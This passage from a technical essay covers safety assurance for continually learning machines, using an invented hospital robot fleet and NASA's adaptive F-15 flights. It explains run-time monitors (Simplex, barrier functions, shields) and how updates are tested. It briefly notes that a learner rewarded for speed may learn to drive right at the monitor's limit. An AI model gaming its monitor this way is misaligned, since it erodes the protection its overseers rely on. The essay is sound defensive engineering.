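The percentages from Zhao and colleagues do not apply to the invented robot. Their study measured whether an agent obeys harmful instructions in a simulated household. The invented robot receives no such instructions, and its person detector does not refuse instructions, so it cannot lose that behaviour. A robot that takes spoken orders and plans with a language model would be a much closer match.

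The way the failures arise does carry over. Chen and colleagues conclude that a harmless piece of experience can become dangerous when a system reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. A corridor speed that a robot learned at three in the morning would be an example if the robot still used it at noon. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) extends the four routes that Shao and colleagues studied to machines with bodies. It also cites robots that taught themselves handling skills beyond their training. These cases show that unsupervised change happens in physical robots, but not that it made those robots less safe. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark for humanoid robots that keep improving themselves. They propose that such a benchmark track how often an update makes the robot less safe, as well as how quickly the robot adapts and how much it forgets.

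Unlike software agents, robots also have bodies that change as wheels wear, sensors drift and technicians replace parts. Nguyen and colleagues say that current safeguards largely overlook these changes. A robot that learned how fast to drive in corridors when its brakes were new may keep driving at those speeds after the brakes have worn, which is unsafe even though its software has not changed. Routine brake tests would catch this if someone compares the results with the robot's current speeds.

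### Differences between robots and the habits of staff

Wear adds to the differences that local learning creates between the 200 robots. Suppose two of them have learned a dangerous speed. An inspector who picks ten robots at random has about a 90% chance of missing both, and the two account for so few of the fleet's hours that its averages will look normal. Sampling works when every unit is the same, so it fails here. The manufacturer would need a limit that every robot enforces on itself, or monitoring that reports each robot separately.

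People adapt too, and an update can suddenly make their habits wrong. Qi and colleagues argue that the safety analysis of a learning system should cover its users as well as the people who supply its data and train its models. Suppose the old detector stopped a robot about three metres from anyone in its way, and porters learned to rely on that distance. The new detector has higher confidence in its detections and stops the robot at one and a half metres. That may be safe according to the braking figures, but a porter pushing a bed sees the robot still moving at two metres, assumes it has failed and swerves. A test of the detector would record a correct detection, so the hospital would be more likely to discover the problem by trying the update on one ward first and asking the porters what had changed.

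## Limiting what the learning component can do

Hazard analysis cannot find every way in which learning might go wrong, and nobody can test every setting a robot might reach while it drives. Engineers can reduce the problem with run-time assurance. They treat the learning component as untrusted and add a small, trusted monitor that overrides it when its commands are about to take the robot out of a safe region. They then gather most of their safety evidence on the monitor. Because the monitor is fixed, that evidence still applies when a hospital robot learns a new corridor speed.

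### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers and to update control software safely during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), so it suits a component that keeps changing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes an unverified controller that does the ordinary work, a monitor that watches for danger, a verified safety controller to fall back on, and a switch between the two controllers. In a hospital robot they would work in this order:

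1. The untrusted controller, which contains the learned corridor speeds, proposes a speed.
2. The monitor measures the clear distance ahead and calculates whether the robot could still stop within it.
3. If it could, the switch passes the proposed speed to the wheels.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the fallback, which only knows how to brake.

A robot moving at speed v travels a distance vt during its reaction time t, and then v²/(2b) while braking at a rate b. Suppose the invented robots react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, a robot covers 0.45 m before the brakes act and about 1.13 m while braking, so it needs about 1.6 m to stop. If it learns to travel at 2 m/s, it needs 0.6 m plus 2 m, or 2.6 m. Increasing the speed by a third therefore increases the stopping distance by about two-thirds.

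Suppose a parked bed leaves 2.2 m of clear floor beyond a corner. A robot can stop in time at 1.5 m/s but not at 2 m/s. If the monitor only compared speed with a fixed maximum, the manufacturer would have to either forbid 2 m/s everywhere or allow it at this corner. The monitor therefore has to check the robot's speed against the clear distance ahead.

The switch also has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If the monitor runs ten times a second, a robot at 2 m/s moves 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor should start the brakes when an obstacle is 2.8 m away. This distance assumes the obstacle is stationary. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 2.3 seconds, during which a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers another 2.3 m, so the robot would need nearly 5 m to stop before they met.

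The manufacturer still has to prove that the monitor, the switch and the brakes work, but that is much less work than proving that every learned speed is safe. The brake tests must cover every speed the robot could learn, so the design also needs a fixed top speed.

Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Before a command is carried out, the system checks that the fallback would still have a safe plan afterwards. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed the check. In simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with this method, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

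In traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over, which is another drawback for a learning system. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the learned controller after an override and then switches back to it. The retrained controller is as unproven as the original, but the guarantee doesn't depend on either. The rule for returning control should be stricter than the rule for taking it away, or a robot near the limit could jerk back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback.

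### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the learned controller alone until the last safe moment and then intervenes fully. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that measures how much safety margin remains. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0, and the controller must keep:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

Here a is a positive constant. The margin h can shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. If h starts at or above zero and the inequality always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−at), so it never becomes negative.

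For the hospital robot, h can be the clear distance d minus the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.3v − v²/2

The clear distance shrinks at speed v as the robot approaches a stationary obstacle. If the robot's acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −v − (0.3 + v)u. With a set to 1 per second, the inequality becomes:

u ≤ (h − v)/(0.3 + v)

At 1.5 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Clear distance | Remaining margin h | What the robot may do |
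|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.4 m | Speed up by at most 0.5 m/s² |
| 3.0 m | 1.4 m | Hardly more than hold its speed; it must begin to slow |
| 2.0 m | 0.4 m | Brake at 0.6 m/s² or harder |
| 1.6 m | 0.0 m | Brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder |

The learned controller can propose any acceleration, and a filter changes it only as much as the limit requires. People in the corridor would see the robot slow down smoothly from about 3 m away.

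This guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set, measures its speed and distance correctly, and moves as the equation predicts. The formula above assumes the brakes respond at once and allows for the 0.3-second delay with spare distance, so the manufacturer would have to check that this distance is enough. There must also always be a command that satisfies the inequality. For this robot there is, because the required braking never exceeds the 1 m/s² the brakes can deliver. A heavier robot on a ramp might reach states in which no available command satisfies it.

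### Shields for reinforcement learners

Some reinforcement learners choose from a list of actions instead of a continuous range. A shield removes the unsafe actions from the list before the learner chooses. Engineers calculate the shield from a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings, together with a rule that the machine must never break. If the robot can choose 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s and has 2 m of clear floor, the shield removes 2 m/s and leaves the others.

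The shield must also remove any action that breaks no rule now but could lead to a position with no safe choices left. The guarantee therefore assumes that the model covers everything the surroundings might do, that the robot knows which state it is in, and that at least one safe action is always available. If the model leaves out doors that open into the corridor, the shield gives no protection against them.

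If a shield stops a robot from driving too fast while it learns, the robot never experiences the results of doing so and may never learn to avoid it. Its behaviour could then become dangerous if a technician later removed the shield. The manufacturer would have to treat the shield as a permanent part of the robot.

### Calculating the safe region by reachability

Reachability analysis can identify which states are safe. It starts with the states that count as failures and works backwards to find every state from which a disturbance could force the machine into failure, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. A learner can try any command well inside this set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge.

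Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Guaranteed safe online learning via reachability*, applied this to a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. They did not need to know the vehicle's motion in advance, but they needed a limit on how sharply it could move. If engineers set such a limit too wide, the safe set shrinks and the learner has little room to explore, but if they set it too narrow, the guarantee fails.

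In *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014) used data to find a better limit. Their system learned the unknown part of the machine's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The system also recalculated the safe set, and it acted more cautiously when observations did not match the model. They tested it in simulation and on a quadrotor.

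For the hospital robots, a cautious manufacturer might assume that braking could be as weak as 0.75 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 1.95 m at 1.5 m/s. After months of data from dry floors, a learned model might raise the minimum to 0.95 m/s² and cut the distance to about 1.6 m. On a freshly mopped corridor, braking could be weaker than that minimum, and the robot would need more room to stop than the model predicts. Learning the limit gives the robot more freedom, but the safety evidence depended on the limit being fixed, so the manufacturer also has to assure how the limit is learned. Exact calculations also become impractical as the number of quantities describing the machine grows, so this method suits a few important motions better than a whole robot.

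### NASA's flights with a learning controller

NASA tested an adaptive controller with a pilot on board in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which aimed to help pilots keep control of damaged aircraft. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. The first phase estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic properties during flight. In the second phase, which began flying in 2006, neural networks adjusted the control commands directly.

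A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal reference model. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, used the remaining error to change their weights 80 times a second. They then added corrections to the controller's commands, which had much the same effect as changing how strongly the controller reacted to errors. The networks received no information about what had failed. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe two simulated failures:

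- Engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. They froze it at its normal position for level flight, and at 2 and 4 degrees from there.
- They changed how the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air. The normal response kept the aircraft stable, so reducing or reversing it made the aircraft progressively less stable.

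The networks were experimental software running on a single computer without a backup, so NASA added safeguards. Engineers capped the size of the networks' weights and set dead zones, so that the networks ignored errors below a threshold. A "floating limiter" let the networks make small corrections quickly and large ones slowly. If a command stayed at the limiter's bounds for too long, or crossed an outer boundary, the research system disengaged and the ordinary flight controls took over. Pilots could also disengage it in three ways. They practised failures in increasing order of severity and flew further than usual from the other aircraft in formation, in case a disengagement jolted their aircraft.

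#### The destabilised aircraft

Adaptation clearly helped when the canards made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. The canard multiplier in the table is 1 in normal flight, and lower values mean a worse failure:

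| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

However, the weights did not reliably settle. At a multiplier of −1.5, a second round of rapid test movements kept changing them, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the controller was reacting more strongly to errors, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that further change could eventually shake the airframe. The networks had no measurement of the stability margin, so they could reduce the tracking error while increasing the risk.

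#### The frozen stabilator

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that adaptation did not consistently improve handling when the stabilator was frozen. It generally improved pitch control, but one of the two pilots unintentionally rocked the aircraft from side to side as his corrections and its movements reinforced each other. On the Cooper–Harper handling scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, he rated sideways control in a precise formation task 7 in two of the three stabilator positions. Without adaptation, he had rated the same task 4 and 3.

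Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of the problem in one of these flights to a single pitch weight that had learned to use roll measurements. Their calculations showed that a change in one roll weight would have corrected it. That weight didn't change because the errors during the rocking stayed within the dead zones, which were meant to prevent learning from trivial errors. NASA had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive flying without a failure.

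The pilots were adapting too. One rated the aircraft 6 and 5 on his first flight with a frozen stabilator and no adaptation, but 3 and 3 on a later flight with the same failure. He had apparently learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally. Comparisons between flights with and without the networks therefore partly measure how much practice the pilot had.

NASA then redesigned the controller. Burken, Hanson and colleagues found in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the first version gave the networks an input calculated from the same error that drove their learning. The matching signals made some weights grow in one direction, and computer delays made the growth worse. The new version removed that input, used smaller and simpler dead zones, slowed learning during large movements, and made unused weights decay.

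With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, pilots rated the precise formation task an average of 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first networks and 3 with the redesigned ones, where lower is better. The largest roll error in a banking test fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesigned networks. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive pilot rating would need more data, but the improvement is credible because the recorded errors also fell. The engineers found it only after flying a version that made handling worse. Bomben and colleagues admitted that the first version needed a great deal of tuning, which they thought contradicted "the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

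### What blocked certification

NASA's safeguards were good enough for research flights with trained pilots in restricted conditions, but they did not lead to a certified product. In 2008 Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence that DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, called for. He judged 19 no harder to produce for adaptive controllers. The other six were the software requirements, the performance requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the life-cycle data. Most of these depend on stating in advance what the controller should do and how a tester would recognise success.

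Some developers argued that they could meet every item with existing methods. Jacklin accepted that they could write the documents, but pointed out that the standard gave no way to measure whether the documents were adequate. The FAA and the engineers it designates had to judge that, and they had no earlier certified adaptive controller to compare with.

The F-15 results show that this was a technical problem as well as a paperwork one. Engineers normally judge a controller by its stability margins, which assume that the controller stays the same. Because the F-15 controller's weights changed as it learned, Bosworth had to hold them at their average values to calculate margins, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. In the frozen-stabilator tests, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had no accepted measure of how much unwanted roll was too much.

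The floating limiter did not solve this either. The rocking happened even though the limiter restricted the size of the networks' commands and how fast they could change. A limit on commands guarantees safety only if someone has shown that every permitted sequence of commands is safe. A monitor that checks the machine's state, as in the stopping-distance example, gives a stronger guarantee.

NASA later commissioned studies of the same obstacle. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013) and *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) both traced it to rules that assume developers finish and verify the software before operation. Nguyen's 2018 NASA talk, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still included a section on certification gaps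 about a decade after the F-15 work. Run-time assurance is attractive partly because developers specify the boundary the learner must not cross instead of everything it may do. They still have to convince a regulator that the boundary is in the right place.

### When the monitor depends on learning

A monitor can only act on what it measures. If the hospital robot's monitor gets its clear distance from the person detector, and the detector misses a wheelchair user, the monitor will calculate correctly from the wrong distance and approve 2 m/s. Retraining the detector would also change the monitor, although the manufacturer's safety case might describe the monitor as fixed.

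For this robot, the obvious remedy is a separate distance sensor that detects any solid object without classifying it. The sensor has to be tested with low footplates, glass doors and bed frames, but the results stay valid when the detector changes. Some other machines have no such alternative. A car has to recognise a temporary road sign to obey it, and measuring the distance to the sign does not help.

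Zheng and colleagues, whose 2026 proposal for machines that use large AI models includes a Simplex layer, accept that perception errors carry over into the monitor's model of the world. They want perception components to report uncertainty and to output "unknown" when they cannot identify something. To be safe, the monitor could then treat "unknown" as "occupied". This helps with ambiguous images, but not when a detector is wrong with high confidence, because it would report nothing unusual.

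Perception is hard to check during operation, as work for the US Navy shows. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for image classifiers that continue to learn. The intended use is tracking activity on ship decks. The monitor can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down. Live images come without correct labels, so it cannot measure accuracy and relies on confidence scores and similar signals instead. These signals were correlated with accuracy in tests on rotated images of digits. The correlation is useful for statistical monitoring but too weak to guarantee that the robot will detect any given person.

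### When the fallback is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow robot in a wide corridor. It is less suitable when the robot is in a fire doorway or in front of a team rushing to a cardiac arrest, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. The F-15's fallback was to return to its ordinary flight controls, but this was least suitable for the severe damage that adaptation was meant to handle. The team did not simulate larger stabilator failures because the sudden switch could have disturbed the aircraft too violently.

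The same team wanted to monitor airframe loads on board, because a damaged aircraft uses its control surfaces in unusual combinations. The load model needed more memory than the flight computer had, and the engineers later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. They instead monitored the loads from the ground and flew only manoeuvres with a predicted load of at most 70% of the design limit. This approach works in a test programme but would be impossible in an emergency.

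Mehmood and colleagues check for a safe way out before each command. If the model is right, this ensures that no command takes away the machine's last safe option, but the check cannot create an option after sudden damage has removed them all. An untested adaptive controller may then be the best remaining choice, and always handing control to the fallback would make things worse. The designers have to decide beforehand which failures the fallback covers.

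### When overrides become routine

Other people have to deal with each override. If the hospital robots' monitor braked without good reason once per robot-hour, the fleet would make 2,000 unnecessary emergency stops a day, some of them in front of porters pushing beds. Staff would soon ask the manufacturer to make the monitor less sensitive. On the F-15, the floating limiter caused no false alarms in normal flying but disengaged the networks a few times during aggressive flying, which is how a pilot might have to fly in an emergency.

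Learning can make overrides more common. If the robot's speed rule rewards quick deliveries and counts an override only as a short delay, the robot may learn to drive as close to the limit as the monitor allows. A brake designed for rare emergencies would then control much of the ordinary driving, and a small error in its distance sensor would matter far more often. The manufacturer could penalise the learner for each override and investigate any robot whose overrides increase.

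*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* gives implementation details for two systems with learned components, which should make the design easier for practitioners to copy. Two examples cannot show how often a monitor would intervene over thousands of hours as a system's behaviour changes. The manufacturer of the hospital fleet could measure this with little extra work by first running the monitor with its brake command disconnected, while the robots still drive at their factory speeds, and counting how often it would have stopped them.

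## Testing each update before release

A trusted monitor limits the harm that can result when the person detector makes mistakes, but the manufacturer of the hospital robots still has to decide each month whether the new detector is good enough to install. The most direct test would be to run the robots with the new detector and see whether anybody gets hurt, but injuries are so rare that this would take much longer than a month.

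### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose injuries happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per robot-hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is:

P(no injury) = e^(−λT)

A clean record could mean that the robots are safe, or that an unsafe fleet has been lucky. To claim 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the manufacturer has to run the robots for so long that a fleet injuring people at the target rate would have at most a 5% chance of such luck. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

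T ≈ 3/λ

To show that the robots meet a target of fewer than one injury per 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 300,000 hours without an injury. At the fleet's 2,000 hours a day, this takes 150 days, and by then the robots will have used five versions of the detector. Each version runs for about 60,000 hours, which is enough to support a claim of fewer than one injury per 20,000 hours, five times weaker than the target.

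Safe robots can fail this test too. A fleet ten times safer than the target would still have a 26% chance of injuring somebody during the 300,000 hours, and after one injury the manufacturer would need about 474,000 hours in total to make the same claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that passing with 95% confidence does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is safe, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

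The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the death rate on American roads as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles, which is also the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Demonstrating some other claims would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A larger fleet would shorten the time but not the distance. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous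 miles, less than a tenth of 275 million.

All these figures are valid only if nothing changes during the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining the hospital robots every month changes the system, and moving their deliveries to the night changes how it is used.

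Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest a partial way round this. If a fixed safety monitor catches nearly all dangerous mistakes, the machine's injury rate may stay roughly constant while its learned parts change, and hours logged with several versions could count towards one total. They call this a first approximation, because a new version makes different mistakes. Suppose the old detector led to 100 dangerous moves a month and the monitor stopped 99 of them. If an update cuts the dangerous moves to 50, but they are of a new kind and the monitor stops only 48, two get through instead of one, and the robot is more dangerous even though its detector has improved. The manufacturer therefore has to test the whole robot with each new detector, as well as the detector by itself.

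### How much the old version's record is worth

Discarding the old record every month would waste relevant evidence, since the new detector does the same job and has probably learned from much of the same data. But counting the old hours in full assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the manufacturer is trying to find out. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to give the old evidence some weight, but not too much.

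Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities that an assessor gives to the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. Hardly anyone could justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited belief that they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below a certain figure. The calculation then uses the prior consistent with that belief that gives the most pessimistic result.

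Suppose the manufacturer has confidence θ, before the robots run, that their injury rate is at most ε, or one per million hours. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ. Otherwise it lies just above the target λ, where an unsafe fleet has the best chance of a clean record. After T hours without an injury, the probability that the rate is no higher than the target is at least:

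θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)]

For the robots' target of one injury per 100,000 hours, the manufacturer would need this much running to reach 95%:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most one per million hours | Injury-free hours needed | Days for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 164 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 87 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 42 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A manufacturer with a weak belief needs more hours than under the zero-failure rule, while one with 95% belief needs none, because the belief already contains the conclusion. The safety argument therefore depends on the grounds for the belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would base the belief on simulation, verification of the safety subsystems, and how similar systems performed over long use.

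The old version's record is another possible source of evidence. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what that record can support when an assessor has a stated confidence that the new software is no worse than the old. They found that starting from the old software's probabilities and updating them with test results from the new software is too optimistic, even though it might seem cautious to an assessor who is certain that the new software is no worse.

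A simplified case shows why. Suppose the old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 uses. If the new program starts with the same odds and passes 500 tests, it is almost certainly perfect, because a program that failed once in 100 uses would nearly always have failed by then. Its expected failure probability drops to about 1 in 15,000. But if the old program was bad, the developers may have turned it into a mediocre one that fails once in 1,000 uses. The new program is then certainly no worse than the old one, but a mediocre program passes 500 tests about 61% of the time, so passing them is weak evidence against this possibility. The expected failure probability after testing is then about 1 in 2,650, nearly six times higher.

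If an assessor doubts that the new software is at least as good as the old, using the old version's record can increase the testing needed. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues assumed that the new software had completed 100,000 test runs without a failure. When the assessor was certain that it was no worse, the result supported a failure probability that would have required 175,000 runs under the zero-failure rule at 99% confidence. When the assessor was 90% confident, the result supported only a claim that would have required 40,394 runs under the same rule. The comparison is rough because it sets an expected value against a confidence bound, and the inputs were chosen for illustration, but it still gives reason to doubt that old evidence always saves work.

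They also found that a vague belief about the old system limits how far testing can lower the estimated failure rate of the new one. If an assessor can say only that the old software probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the conservative estimate for the new software never falls below 1 in 1,000, however much it is tested. The estimate can fall further if the assessor can justify some probability that the old software had no faults at all. An engineer might justify that for the small program that applies a robot's brakes, but hardly for a detector known to miss 1% of people.

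More recent work gives modest weight to old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios complete, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving would add very little. The car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work, so their ratio doesn't apply to a retrained detector.

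*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more pessimistic about machine learning, arguing that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain how the models work. This objection is strong where engineers hope to justify an improvement by examining the change. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that confidence in a replacement might come from a fixed bug or an added safety check, but retraining offers neither, and it may alter every weight in the network. The manufacturer can still run the old and new detectors on the same people and count the misses, but the old evidence supports the new version only if that comparison is sound.

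### The acceptance test

A detector's misses are much more common than injuries, so the manufacturer can measure them before release. It first has to choose a reference, which should be the detector the hospital originally approved, with its 1% miss rate. It also has to choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance the test allows. A margin of zero would be hard to apply because no finite test can show that two detectors are exactly equal.

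If the margin is half a percentage point, a detector that misses 1.5% of people or more is unacceptable. Even this small margin allows nearly 50% more misses than a 1% miss rate, so the manufacturer should derive the margin from the safety case before it sees any results.

Two kinds of mistake determine the size of the test. A one-sided 5% test gives a detector at the 1.5% limit at most a 5% chance of passing. Power is the chance that a detector as good as the reference passes, and 80% is a common choice. The number of labelled encounters is approximately:

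n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

The two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With a miss rate p of 0.01 and a margin δ of 0.005, n is about 2,450. The measured miss rate then has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the new detector passes if it misses no more than about 1.17% of people in the test. This calculation assumes that results vary as they would for a detector that misses 1% of people. Results for a detector at the 1.5% limit vary more, and allowing for that raises n to about 3,220, so a careful manufacturer would use the larger sample.

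Other measures matter besides misses, because a detector that reported a person in every image would miss nobody but would prevent the robot from ever moving. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. For the robots, the measures would include false alarms, which cause emergency stops.

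The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of people in the test. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) base their estimates on the operational profile, which describes how often a system will receive each kind of input. They also check how a model handles slightly altered versions of each input, since it can get one image right and a nearly identical one wrong. They designed the method for models whose training is complete, so the manufacturer would have to repeat it for each release and revise the profile whenever the robots' work changed.

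#### Testing subgroups

The manufacturer also has to apply the limit to each small group separately. The detector that learned from a month of quiet nights would easily pass an overall test, but its 4% miss rate for wheelchair users is above the 1.5% limit.

That fault was large, and the 500 encounters with wheelchair users in the release test are too few to check for a smaller one. A detector that misses 1.5% of wheelchair users would miss three or fewer out of 500 nearly 6% of the time, so a test that passes such a detector at most 5% of the time can allow only two misses. A detector as good as the original would pass that test about one time in eight. To test wheelchair users as thoroughly as everyone else, the manufacturer needs at least 2,450 encounters with them. If they make up 5% of the people in the corridors, collecting that many through ordinary driving would take about 49,000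 encounters in total. Inviting wheelchair users to take part in trials would be quicker.

Each extra group makes the test harder to pass. If the manufacturer tests ten groups, each with 80% power, a detector that is as good as the original in all of them has only about an 11% chance of passing every test. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 5,300 encounters per group. Allowing the detector to fail in one or two groups would make the test easier to pass, but the people in those groups would bear the risk. It is better to test a few groups that the hazard analysis gives a reason to single out, such as wheelchair users, children and people lying on the floor.

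### Bio-creep

Small losses can add up when each new detector is compared with the one it will replace. If the test allows every update a miss rate half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's, twelve monthly updates could raise the miss rate from 1% to 7% in a year, even though each version met the standard. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when a drug slightly worse than the standard treatment passes a trial and then becomes the standard for the next trial.

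An update that worsens performance by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing, so a loss that large every month is the extreme case. Updates with smaller losses pass much more often. With 2,450 encounters, an update that raises the miss rate from 1% to 1.2% passes a little under half the time.

Feng and colleagues simulated this for medical software that retrains after approval. Their models sorted patients into two groups, and they measured sensitivity, the share of real cases a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The margin was five points on each. They compared six policies for approving updates, running each simulation 50 times. The table shows the sensitivity of the approved model in three of their five settings. In the first, the developer's proposals slowly got worse. In the second, they improved for a while, then alternately declined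 and recovered. In the third, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, fluctuating proposals | Average sensitivity, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
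| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against all approved versions, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a reward for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first column shows bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each step looked like a fair trade, but two steps together left both measures worse. Sensitivity fell by about seven points when proposals were tested against the last approved version, and testing against the first version instead prevented nearly all of that decline.

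The second column shows the weakness of comparing updates only with the first version. Once the models had improved, later versions that had lost much of the gain still passed because they were acceptable compared with the original. The same could happen with the hospital robots. If a new detector cuts the miss rate to 0.6%, a later one that misses 1.1% could still pass against the original, despite nearly doubling the number of misses. The manufacturer should therefore keep the original as a fixed reference and also require each update to be non-inferior to the best version so far.

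Feng and colleagues' two remedies compare each proposed update with every version approved before it. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. Both remedies also limit the number of mistakes allowed across the whole series of tests. Repeated testing is a problem even if every update is compared with a fixed reference. If the manufacturer tests twelve detectors that are all exactly at the limit, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, provided the tests are independent.

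Under the remedies, each test uses up part of the permitted chance of error, and the developer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. Under the second remedy, the developer can also gain more by proving that a version is better than earlier ones. The robot manufacturer could instead divide a 5% chance of error equally among the year's twelve tests, which is simpler, but each test would then need about 4,800 encounters instead of 2,450.

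The third column shows that when the developer's models really were improving, approving every update gave the best average sensitivity, because the other policies required proof first and patients went on using a worse model in the meantime. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about the same level. Feng and colleagues also admit that their remedies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

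The remedies also depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, so a bad update could look good when tested. The policy with a limit on bad approvals finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was about two and a half percentage points lower under this policy than without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that limit errors when the data shift. A hospital could face the same problem on a small scale if a detector passed its test in summer and then had to recognise people in winter coats.

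### Keeping the test set protected

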